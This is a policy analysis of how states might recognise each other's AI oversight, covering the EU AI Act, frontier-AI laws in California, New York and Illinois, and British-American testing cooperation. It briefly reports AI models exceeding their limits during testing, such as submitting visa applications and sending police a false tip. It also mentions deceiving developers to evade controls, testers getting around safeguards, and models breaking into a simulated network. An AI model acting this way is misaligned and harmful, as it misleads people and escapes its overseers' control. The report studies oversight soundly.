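If recognition of AI inspectors depended on a list of named laws, any revision of those laws could end it, and either side could then refuse to update the list to win a concession on another subject. An automatic grace period of a few months would at least give inspectors time to learn the new requirements.

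### What Article 39 of the AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act allows bodies outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies, the conformity assessment bodies that member states have authorised to check products under EU law (European Commission, *Article 39*). The EU must have an agreement with the country under whose law the foreign body was set up. The body must also either meet the requirements for notified bodies in Article 31, such as independence and competent staff, or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance".

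"Equivalent" here applies to the assessor, not to the foreign country's AI law. A testing company in a country with no AI statute could in principle qualify, because it would check AI systems against the EU's requirements. This arrangement is closer to the product agreement between Britain and the United States than to the medicines annex, in which inspectors report facts and the host applies its own rules to them.

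*Recital 127* of the EU AI Act encourages such agreements, though a recital only explains a law's purpose and creates no duties of its own. Under the recital, the Commission should "actively explore" international instruments for this purpose and pursue mutual recognition agreements in particular, which the recital ties to the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. But the recital leaves the choice of partners to the Commission, and Article 39 gives a foreign country no right to an agreement.

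### Why Article 39 leaves out frontier models

Article 39 is in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which are defined mostly by their use, for example in hiring or medical diagnosis. A separate chapter sets out the duties on general-purpose models, including incident reporting for the most capable ones. The Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models directly. These developers do not need a certificate from a notified body, so there is none for a foreign body to issue.

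Even among high-risk systems, outside checks are less common than one might expect. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026) set out which procedure applies to which system. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which assesses and monitors the private companies that carry out these checks.

| AI system | Who checks it before it goes on sale | Possible role for a foreign body |
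|---|---|---|
| Biometric system that does not fully follow official standards | A notified body | Yes, under an agreement |
| Biometric system that fully follows them | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers | Only if the provider wants an outside check |
| System for education, employment or most other listed uses | The provider | None |
| AI in a product that already needs an outside check, such as many medical devices | The assessor required by that product's own law | Depends on that law and any agreement under it |
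| General-purpose model | No conformity assessment | None |

A foreign laboratory could still evaluate a general-purpose model, and the developer could send the results to the Commission, but Article 39 would not oblige the Commission to give them any particular weight. To use Article 39 for frontier models, the EU would first have to require outside assessment of those models and then extend the article to cover it.

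### Delays and too few assessors

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules because member states were late in designating regulators and assessment bodies, and the official technical standards were not ready (European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025)). The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the final law postponed the rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

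Until those duties apply, a foreign body has little mandatory work to do under Article 39, and a foreign government has little reason to negotiate an agreement. The delay does leave time for negotiation, and a shortage of European assessors would make foreign ones more valuable, since companies might otherwise wait months for a certificate. But foreign bodies cannot check a system against standards that do not exist yet. If European authorities have hardly begun to assess their own bodies, they also have little experience to draw on when judging a foreign one.

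The EU would also need to decide how far to trust private assessors. Medicine inspectors work for public authorities, whereas notified bodies are usually companies that the provider hires. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this arrangement. A provider may choose the most lenient assessor, and an agreement with a foreign country would give it more assessors to choose from.

The FDA's method could reduce this danger. Before accepting a foreign testing company, B could ask for four of its past reports, the training records of the people who wrote them, and a list of its clients and what they pay. B's officials could also watch it test a model. These checks would take B some staff time, but much less than testing every model itself.

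## Equivalence clauses in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act does not cover frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have written equivalence tests that do. Under each state's law, a developer can meet certain duties by complying with a federal standard if a state agency finds that standard substantially equivalent or stricter. The clauses operate within one federation, so no state assesses a foreign government's rules. They also concern duties to report incidents, plan for risks and undergo audits, rather than licences. They are still worth studying because legislators had to specify who decides, what counts as equivalent and how acceptance ends.

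### How the clauses work

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) contains the oldest of the three clauses. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. A developer that declares to the office that it will rely on that document meets California's incident-reporting rules as long as it complies with the document. If it doesn't comply, it violates California law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The arrangement resembles the substituted compliance that American regulators granted European clearing houses, except that breaching the other regime's rule automatically breaches the host's law too.

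Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance in which it asks developers to report serious incidents within seven days. California's own deadline is usually 15 days, so its office could designate the guidance as stricter. A developer that had declared its reliance on the guidance would then break California law by reporting an incident on the tenth day, even though it would have met California's own deadline.

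The federal guidance doesn't have to be binding for this to happen. California's office may designate a document that merely "states standards", and the developer's declaration makes those standards enforceable under state law. In California, a developer that declares would avoid filing a short report with the date of the incident, a description and the reasons it qualifies, but would risk a state penalty for breaching a federal standard that might carry no penalty of its own.

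### What each state would accept

The equivalence clauses in New York's RAISE Act (as printed by the New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), follow the same steps but differ in scope.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, in consultation with the attorney general |
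| Power or duty | May designate, by regulation | May designate, by regulation | Must designate, on its website |
| What the federal standard must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, treatment of catastrophic risk, and independent audits |
| State duties a developer can meet this way | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act, read literally |

California and New York set two conditions. The federal document's requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as a biological attack. The second condition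 does not require proof that the document reduces this risk. None of the three laws defines "substantially equivalent".

Illinois requires more. The federal document must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois Act, and it must require independent audits of developers' risk assessments and incident reporting. Because the document must meet every condition, a federal rule that covered only incident reporting, however strict, would not exempt a developer even from Illinois's incident reporting requirement.

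Unlike Illinois, California and New York do not require audits, so a federal rule would have no audit requirement to match there. To satisfy opponents, California's legislators dropped a plan to require audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York's original law required yearly audits, but legislators removed that requirement when they amended the law in March 2026, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

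Illinois has a stricter test but offers wider relief. A developer that complies with a designated federal standard counts as complying with "this Act", which also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to register and pay fees. A federal standard can be designated without covering any of these. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, interprets the clause more narrowly, as covering only the corresponding requirements. This reading is more sensible because otherwise employees could lose their protection against retaliation when a developer complies with a federal audit rule.

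The states also differ in what they would learn about incidents. Under all three clauses, a federal rule can qualify even if it doesn't require reports to the state. But Cooley notes that a developer using New York's clause must send the state a copy of each federal report when it files the report. California has no such requirement, so its office might learn nothing about an incident that a developer reported only to the federal government. The office's yearly public summary of incidents, which starts in January 2027, would leave out any incident the office had not reviewed.

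### Designating a standard and revoking it

None of the three agencies appears to have designated a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, a September 2026 comparison of the clauses, treats designation as a future step. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027. Illinois's agency will then have to designate at least one federal document, even though probably none meets the conditions for designation.

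If a designated standard stops meeting the conditions, California's office must revoke the designation, and developers can no longer rely on it. Cooley describes New York's mechanism as mirroring California's, so New York's office probably has a similar duty. Illinois's agency only has to issue "updated guidance documents" on its website. The Illinois clause has no provision for the agency to end a developer's reliance, which continues until the developer withdraws its declaration. A court would probably decide that a standard the agency has removed from its list is no longer designated, but a developer could argue otherwise.

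### The federal demand for incident reports

On 9 October 2026 the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models. President Trump had set up the task force five days earlier under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of Anthropic's models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing, and an Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The leaders said reporting was "not optional" in a statement that *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published in full.

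The demand, made in a statement to a news outlet, cited no statute, set no deadline in hours or days, and did not define an incident or name a penalty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, still had to build the reporting system. Two days later, Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He said the task force's approach built on an accord that AI companies had signed voluntarily. The demand was therefore apparently not legally binding, though a company that needs the government's goodwill might well obey it.

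The demand's lack of legal force would not disqualify it in California or New York, where the agencies may designate guidance, though a press statement probably does not count as a guidance document. The demand is stricter than state law on timing, because companies must disclose incidents "immediately". It is also broader, because the state laws cover mainly incidents that injure or kill people, cause catastrophic harm, or involve a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The visa applications were almost certainly not critical safety incidents under any of the three laws.

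The federal demand is too vague to serve the same function as state law, although it would look stricter in a quick comparison. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, at least eight days later. Nobody can say whether that would count as immediate, whereas California's attorney general could easily show that a report missed the state's 15-day deadline. The task force's leaders also did not specify what a report must contain. Their stated purpose of protecting government systems, national security and the public only partly overlaps with preventing catastrophic risk.

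Neither California nor New York could reasonably designate the October version of the demand as equivalent. Illinois could not designate it at all, because the demand requires no audits.

California and New York could accept the system that Michael builds if the government published a definition of an incident at least as broad as the states' own, a 72-hour deadline, shortened to 24 hours for imminent danger to life, and an explicit aim of reducing catastrophic risk. Illinois would still refuse the system unless it also included audits and comparable risk-management rules. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

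The voluntary federal testing framework of June 2026 is a weaker candidate for equivalence because it concerns access to models before release, not the incident reporting that all three states require.

### Less duplication and a weaker case for pre-emption

The clauses could benefit developers by letting them follow one rule instead of several. The three states built their laws on a common template, but developers must still track different agencies, audit duties and whistleblower rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The saving would be small in California and New York, because incident reports are short and New York asks for copies anyway. It would be much larger in Illinois, where a developer could avoid paying for two sets of audits.

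The clauses may also help the state laws avoid pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can pre-empt state laws expressly, or courts can infer pre-emption, for instance because a state law obstructs a federal one. Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses weaken the case for implied pre-emption because they let state officials ease conflicts between state and federal rules. This seems right, but only if an agency has designated the federal rule in question. The clauses offer no protection against express pre-emption, which the White House has urged Congress to adopt. California's law provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

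Congress can override state AI laws, which gives the states a reason to accept federal standards. If California refused them all, Congress would have a stronger case for abolishing California's law. A host country deciding whether to accept foreign standards does not have this reason, because no foreign government can abolish its laws.

Illinois's clause can also put pressure on Congress, because federal rules can replace the state's under the clause only if they include audits. Congress can instead pre-empt the Illinois law expressly. The law firm Akerman reports that supporters of SB 315 openly used the bill to promote national policy, and that its sponsor in the Illinois House, Daniel Didech, preferred federal action. The state House passed the bill by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

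### Agency discretion and weakened federal rules

The main objection to the clauses is that they give agencies too much discretion. In California and New York, an agency may decline to designate a federal standard that plainly qualifies. Developers have no right to request a decision, and the clauses set no deadline for one. An agency could also accept a standard that is too weak, because "substantially equivalent" is a loose term. California's emergency office and New York's financial regulator could reach opposite conclusions about the same federal rule.

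A federal rule could also become weaker after a state has accepted it. California might designate a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, and a later administration might extend the deadline to 60 days. A developer that had declared its reliance on the rule could then argue that it only had to meet the 60-day deadline until California revoked the designation. The office would have to revoke it, but changing a regulation takes time, and officials might hesitate to provoke the federal government. Canada lost its status for rating agencies because the EU's rules had become stricter, whereas here the accepted rules could become laxer, perhaps because developers had lobbied for it. An agency could reduce this risk by designating only the version of a federal rule in force on a given date.

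Weak federal enforcement matters less than weak federal rules, because a breach of the designated standard violates state law and a state's attorney general could act even if federal officials did nothing. Most of the arrangements in finance and aviation leave the host more dependent on the home regulator. But the attorney general would first have to learn of the breach, and New York's requirement to send copies makes that more likely than California's rules do.

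### Accepting a foreign standard

None of the three agencies can designate a foreign law under these clauses. Yet the state laws apply to any developer in the world whose models users in those states can access, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A French developer that already reports serious incidents to the European Commission would have to report to the American states as well.

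A different Illinois bill comes closer to international recognition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer would be treated as meeting both publication requirements if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements for general-purpose models. The legislature would accept the EU requirements in the statute itself, so no agency would have to compare the two regimes. Developers would know in advance that this agreement was sufficient, but no Illinois official would be responsible for checking whether the EU had later relaxed its requirements.

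An international agreement could apply the enforcement rule in the three enacted laws to foreign licences. State B could accept State A's licence and treat any breach of its conditions as a breach of B's own law. If A's regulator ignored a developer's failure to secure its model weights, B could still fine the developer. B's courts would then have to interpret A's licence, which is harder than it is for a California court to interpret a US federal rule. B would also need copies of the developer's reports to A in order to learn of breaches.

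## Sharing frontier AI test results: the British and American institutes

A host state that accepts a foreign AI licence also relies on the tests behind it. Britain and the United States have tested frontier models together and shared results since 2024, but neither is publicly known to have accepted the other's result instead of running its own test. In 2026 the US government reportedly made the British wait for new American models, which raised the more basic question of whether a foreign evaluator can get a model to test at all.

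Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications. Its American counterpart has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

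Neither institute grants licences. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British one cannot compel a company to share a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill. Each side ought to have a reason to cooperate, because the Americans have the developers and the British have more money for testing.

### The joint tests of 2024

The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. They said their institutes would share information about models' capabilities and risks, develop common methods, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. The memorandum created no legal duties, so neither institute had to send the other a particular report or act on one it received.

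The closest either institute came to relying on the other was in June 2024. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the British institute shared its test results with the American one. The American institute did not announce its own access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI until August, so the British results probably covered things it could not yet test itself. No American permission depended on those results, because the United States did not license models.

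By the autumn both institutes had access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release and published a joint report on each. Both reports covered hacking, biology and software development. The first also covered Claude's safeguards, which both institutes found they could routinely get around.

Otherwise the reports contain little evidence of whether the two institutes agreed, because each mostly ran its own tests. They gave the models different hacking problems, for example, so nobody could compare the scores directly. If one institute had set up its problems badly, the other's results would not have revealed it. Dividing the work lets them test more in a short time, which is sensible when a developer wants to release a model within weeks. But an institute that wanted to know whether it could rely on the other would have to repeat some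 of the other's tests.

### The international network's exercises

Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In its first joint exercise, several members tested the same openly available model from Meta and found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the score. Exercises in 2025 covered safeguards in ten languages and then AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Participants in the agent exercise said they were mainly studying testing methods and were less interested in the models' scores.

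This helps prepare for recognition, because the institutes can find out why their results differ before a licence depends on the answer. It is weaker evidence that two institutes would agree about an unreleased model if each had only a few days to test it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. If two institutes run the same test in Inspect and get different results, they can quickly rule out some explanations for the difference. But a mistake in a shared test would produce the same wrong result in every country that used it.

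Other governments already rely on British results informally. In April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test Claude Mythos for safety, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She also promised that Britain would use the institutes' July meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models.

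CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* claims that governments depend on the British institute's evaluations of more than 30 models. If so, they do it mostly because they have no alternative. A government that can't get an unreleased model can't test it, so the British result doesn't replace a test of its own. No government appears to have assessed the British institute first, whereas the FDA assessed European medicine inspectorates before relying on their work.

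### The restriction on British access in 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners. The British institute had not tested it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*).

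On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. The evidence therefore comes from unnamed officials in both governments, and the British government's public statement did not deny the request.

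The American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This motive is reasonable, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before the software's owners have fixed them.

The official also called this "our policy with every new frontier model", while Business Standard described it as a change of policy. In June a British minister had told the House of Lords that the institute had access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), and it tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before that model's release in September. Both descriptions could be right, since American officials may always have wanted to go first, and the British may have had little reason to mind as long as they still got access before release.

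It is less certain that the request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, because the company gave no reason. It did say it was coordinating with the US government to expand access, which suggests the government had some say. Anthropic also had a recent reason to be careful. It had suspended two models for all its customers to comply with the June export controls, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

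The Telegraph is the only source for the reversal of the request. On 11 October it reported that the administration had dropped the request and that American developers could again give the institute early access. Other outlets repeated the story and credited the Telegraph, but got no immediate confirmation from the White House or the companies.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but they too cite the Telegraph, and 17 days is the gap between the two newspaper reports. By then, 40 days had passed since the release of Mythos 5.1. Whether the institute later received that model is not public.

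Later events are consistent with the Telegraph's report but don't prove it. OpenAI said that the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*). The institute could also have done this under the original request, if American officials had finished their own tests first.

In the Gulfstream dispute, President Trump had to threaten Canada's aircraft industry to put pressure on its regulator. American officials could hold up a foreign AI evaluator's work more easily, by informally asking two companies to withhold cooperation. Any state that plans to validate American licences has this problem.

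British politicians could make the institute's access less dependent on goodwill. In September a parliamentary committee proposed establishing the institute in law (Mondaq). Parliament could then, for example, ban companies from selling a frontier model in Britain until the institute had tested it. American officials could still refuse to allow the model's release, and Britain would then have to accept it untested or go without it.

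A recognition agreement could deal with this more directly. State A would promise either not to obstruct State B's testers or to delay them for no more than a fixed period, say 14 days, while it fixed its own systems. If A broke the promise, B would not have to accept A's licence for that model.

### The British-Canadian partnership and the Paris call

In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on AI safety. Their statement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer published, is one of the few intergovernmental texts on frontier AI that mention recognition. The two governments will collaborate on "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices".

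The governments want to recognise security practices, such as ways of guarding a model's weights. The statement doesn't mention licences or test results, or specify who would do the recognising. A British regulator might one day accept that a developer which follows a Canadian security standard has met the British one, but the two countries first have to write those standards, and the statement sets no deadline for that.

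Its testing provisions are even more modest. The two governments will establish regular exchanges on models' capabilities and evaluation methods. They will only explore exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations, so neither has to run tests for the other or accept the other's tests.

The most practical part may be the plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An institute cannot publish everything it learns about a model's ability to help with weapons, and a foreign evaluator needs those details to judge the test. But this channel involves the United States, and most of the states that might want to rely on British results would have no access to it.

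*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed cooperation of this sort on a larger scale, with institutes in like-minded countries writing standards together, including safety thresholds for frontier models. Such a group could work faster than the established international bodies, which typically revise a standard every five years, but its standards would have less legitimacy because few countries would have helped write them. Two institutes working alone would be faster still, but they would represent even fewer countries.

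The Paris call for AI safety and security followed in November with more signatories. Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings, and shut systems down when something goes wrong. The signatories also agreed to disclose models' capabilities and risks and to follow common technical standards.

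The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit does not list Britain as a signatory. Of the six states that signed, only Canada and France appear in The Star's list of countries with institutes like the British one, so the other four would need someone else to do the testing.

BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The commitments also give the companies a lot of discretion. If the White House again asked Anthropic to keep a model from foreign testers, the company could let an American organisation examine it and still say it had allowed independent testing. None of the listed commitments obliges a state to accept another state's result.

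On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening the British institute's expertise to other countries. His office announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A state without a testing institute could gain a lot from this, but it would still depend on the access that American companies, and perhaps American officials, gave the British institute.

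### What an evaluator needs before relying on a foreign test

The next day, the British institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that experts had built to be hard to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats in the institute's report. Another state would need at least four kinds of information to use the result in a licensing decision.

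| What the relying state must know | Why it matters | The British test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Developers change models and safeguards up to release and afterwards | OpenAI says that the institute tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards |
| Access | Testers who see only the public product may miss what the model can do without its safeguards | The models' safeguards were off |
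| Methods | More attempts, better tools or a larger budget can raise the score | The institute said that all its results could improve with better tools, more money or human help |
| Conditions | An unrealistic test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is | Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start |

The models might do worse against a company with a good security team, and better with a skilled criminal to guide them. A state that read only the headline could therefore overestimate or underestimate them. The completion times also need care, because TRT Haber reports that one of the models finished in a little over five hours, while Help Net Security gives a median of over fifteen. The first figure is probably from a fast run.

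The number of attempts matters most when a test finds nothing. Suppose A's institute asks a model to complete a dangerous task 20 times, and the model fails every time. If the model's true success rate were 5% per attempt, there would still be a 36% chance of 20 failures (0.95 to the power of 20). A criminal who tried the same model 50 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success. B should therefore ask how many attempts A's testers made.

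B also has to know that the model on sale is the one A tested. A's regulator could record a hash of the weights, a short code computed from them that changes if anyone alters them. B's inspectors could compare it with the hash of the model on the developer's servers. The hash wouldn't cover safeguards that run as separate software, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, so the developer would have to report changes to those.

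Secrecy makes the methods harder to check. A's institute may refuse to share its questions about biological weapons because they could help a criminal, and because developers could train models to do well on them if they leaked. B could instead give A's institute an older model that B had already studied closely, without sharing its findings, and see whether A's staff found the same dangerous capabilities. A team that missed half of them would probably miss some in a new model too.

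B doesn't need this much assurance for every result. If A's testers show that a model can do something dangerous, B can check the record of the successful attempt and act on it, even if it knows little about the testers' general competence. A report that the model is safe depends much more on that competence. Two states could therefore start by accepting each other's warnings, and accept findings of safety only after each had tested the other's evaluators.

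## The proposal to certify whole jurisdictions for AI oversight

Every state that wants to rely on foreign AI tests has to assess the foreign testers, so states repeat each other's work. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving this job to one international body, the International AI Organization (IAIO). The IAIO would judge how well each state regulates AI, and states that failed would lose trade with the others. As of 2026, no government appears to have set up such a body.

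### What the organisation would certify

The IAIO would certify states and leave companies to national regulators. To be certified, a state would have to satisfy the IAIO that it had written the international standards into its own law and could reliably enforce them. A state that had copied the standards into statute but had only four inspectors would probably meet the first requirement and fail the second.

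Trager and colleagues leave the standards open but sketch one version, in which each state would license:

- the development and release of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations;
- companies that train large models, which would have to show that their systems are secure;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers.

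The EU, California, New York and Illinois do not license models, so none would qualify under this version of the proposal, though they might under a looser standard.

A small state could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, while its own authorities imposed any penalties. This would be cheaper than building a regulator, but the IAIO would then be certifying the state based partly on its own monitoring. Assigning monitoring and certification to separate departments would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it.

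### Why members would enforce the bans

Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains use AI from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to sell that state advanced chips and other things developers need.

The import ban would be easiest to apply to models and AI services sold openly. A bank regulator, for example, could find out which model a fraud-detection service runs on. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, but a ban on every product made with AI would be close to unenforceable, because a customs officer could not tell whether a shirt had been designed with a chatbot from an uncertified state.

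States often agree on a punishment and then leave others to bear the cost. The proposal therefore includes an optional rule that a state must apply both bans to keep its own certificate. Suppose state C has $2 billion of AI trade a year with state D, which has just lost its certificate, and $30 billion with the other members. Without the rule, C could keep its $2 billion by ignoring the bans and hoping that the others apply them. Under the rule, C would risk losing its own certificate, and with it the $30 billion.

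Members would enforce the bans by default and would have to act together to avoid doing so. But the IAIO would still have to withdraw C's certificate, and C's allies may object. Some of the reluctance to punish would move from national governments to the organisation's board.

The rule also makes the arrangement fragile. If D is a very large market and C's trade with it is worth $40 billion, C does better to leave the organisation and keep trading with D. The remaining members then have less to lose by leaving too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade of departures. They also expect the strict version to need more political will at the start than one in which members only have to enforce the bans. In a shorter article, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest beginning with a few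 major players.

### ICAO's audits and the FAA's ratings

The proposal borrows most from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits national regulators against common safety standards. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, its auditors used 790 questions between 2022 and 2024. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it satisfies. The world average in 2024 was about 68.7%.

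Each question counts equally, so a state could score well while failing the few that matter most. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for priority questions. It publishes the results and helps states improve, but other governments decide whether a bad score has consequences.

In the United States, the FAA imposes such consequences. It began assessing foreign regulators after a foreign airline had a major accident in New York in 1990. It makes its own assessment against ICAO's standards and puts each country in Category 1 (compliant) or Category 2 (not compliant). Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a Category 2 country's airlines that already fly to the United States may continue at their current level under closer surveillance, but may not add or change services. Those that do not yet fly there may not start. Both groups can still offer new flights by leasing aircraft and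 crew from a properly supervised airline elsewhere. These restrictions are narrower than Trager and colleagues suggest when they write that the FAA can prohibit a non-compliant country's airlines from operating in the United States.

A similar rule for AI would block a state's new models but let dangerous ones already in use stay on sale, just as a clause in the aviation agreement protects earlier approvals.

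### Whether bad ratings change what states do

Countries that the FAA downgrades tend to fix the problems with their regulators. India lost its Category 1 rating in January 2014 and regained it in April 2015. The main finding against it was a shortage of flight operations inspectors, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*. While Mexico was in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023, its airlines could not open new US routes, and US airlines could not sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own names (Crónica's *México, bajo la lupa de EU con nueva evaluación de seguridad aérea* (2026)).

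The prospect of an audit also has some effect. Before the FAA visited India in November 2026, the Indian regulator carried out two rounds of airline inspections and planned a third. These inspections are useful, but a burst of them before a visit is weak evidence of what the regulator does in other years. The FAA's influence also depends on whether a country's airlines want to fly to the United States. It assessed Kazakhstan in September 2026 while Air Astana was seeking permission for US flights, according to CAPA's *US FAA completes IASA in Kazakhstan* (2026).

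The FAA gives countries a chance to correct problems first. It reviewed Mexico again in August 2026 and made 21 observations on 339 items. It planned to return in December to check the corrections and report its result in February 2027 (Cuarto Poder's *Mantiene México categoría 1 en seguridad aérea* (2026)). An AI certifier could follow the same steps, but six months is a long time to leave a badly regulated developer with full market access.

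Evidence from ICAO's own audits is more mixed. The average score of 159 states rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Scores on the five elements covering matters such as regulations, organisation and staff training rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, but those on licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety issues rose by only about 3.7. By 2024 states averaged 78.3% on having an aviation law and 57.1% on resolving the safety problems they found. A parliament can pass a law in a year, but a regulator needs longer to learn to use it, so an AI certifier should expect the same pattern.

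ICAO compared successive audits of the same states and found that 50 scores had risen, by an average of 21 points, and 39 had fallen, by an average of 15. ICAO takes this as a sign that its programme works. The average score rose, but over two-fifths of the scores fell, so an old certificate would be a poor guide to a state's present condition.

Costa Rica's score, for example, fell from 89.7% in 2017 to 61.9% in late 2025, according to La Nación's *Costa Rica cae en nota de seguridad aérea de OACI*. On the licensing of aviation staff it fell from 91.3% to 39.2%. The country had been in the FAA's Category 2 from 2019 until early 2021, so the pressure of a downgrade had not produced a lasting improvement in its ICAO score. (ICAO revises its questions from time to time, which makes scores eight years apart harder to compare.)

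Nigeria's score, by contrast, rose from 70.1% in 2023 to 91.5% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. But ICAO reached the second figure through a validation mission, which checks whether a state has corrected the faults found earlier. These missions are much more likely to raise a score than a new full audit, which can find new faults.

None of this shows how many accidents the audits prevented. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite enormous growth in traffic. But aircraft became far safer over those 75 years for other reasons too, and ICAO credits its audits only in combination with better technology and other safety measures.

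### The FATF's separate grades for law and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, grades a country's laws and its results separately. Assessors from other countries carry out the reviews, as they do for the Basel bank rules, but the Basel programme does not grade results.

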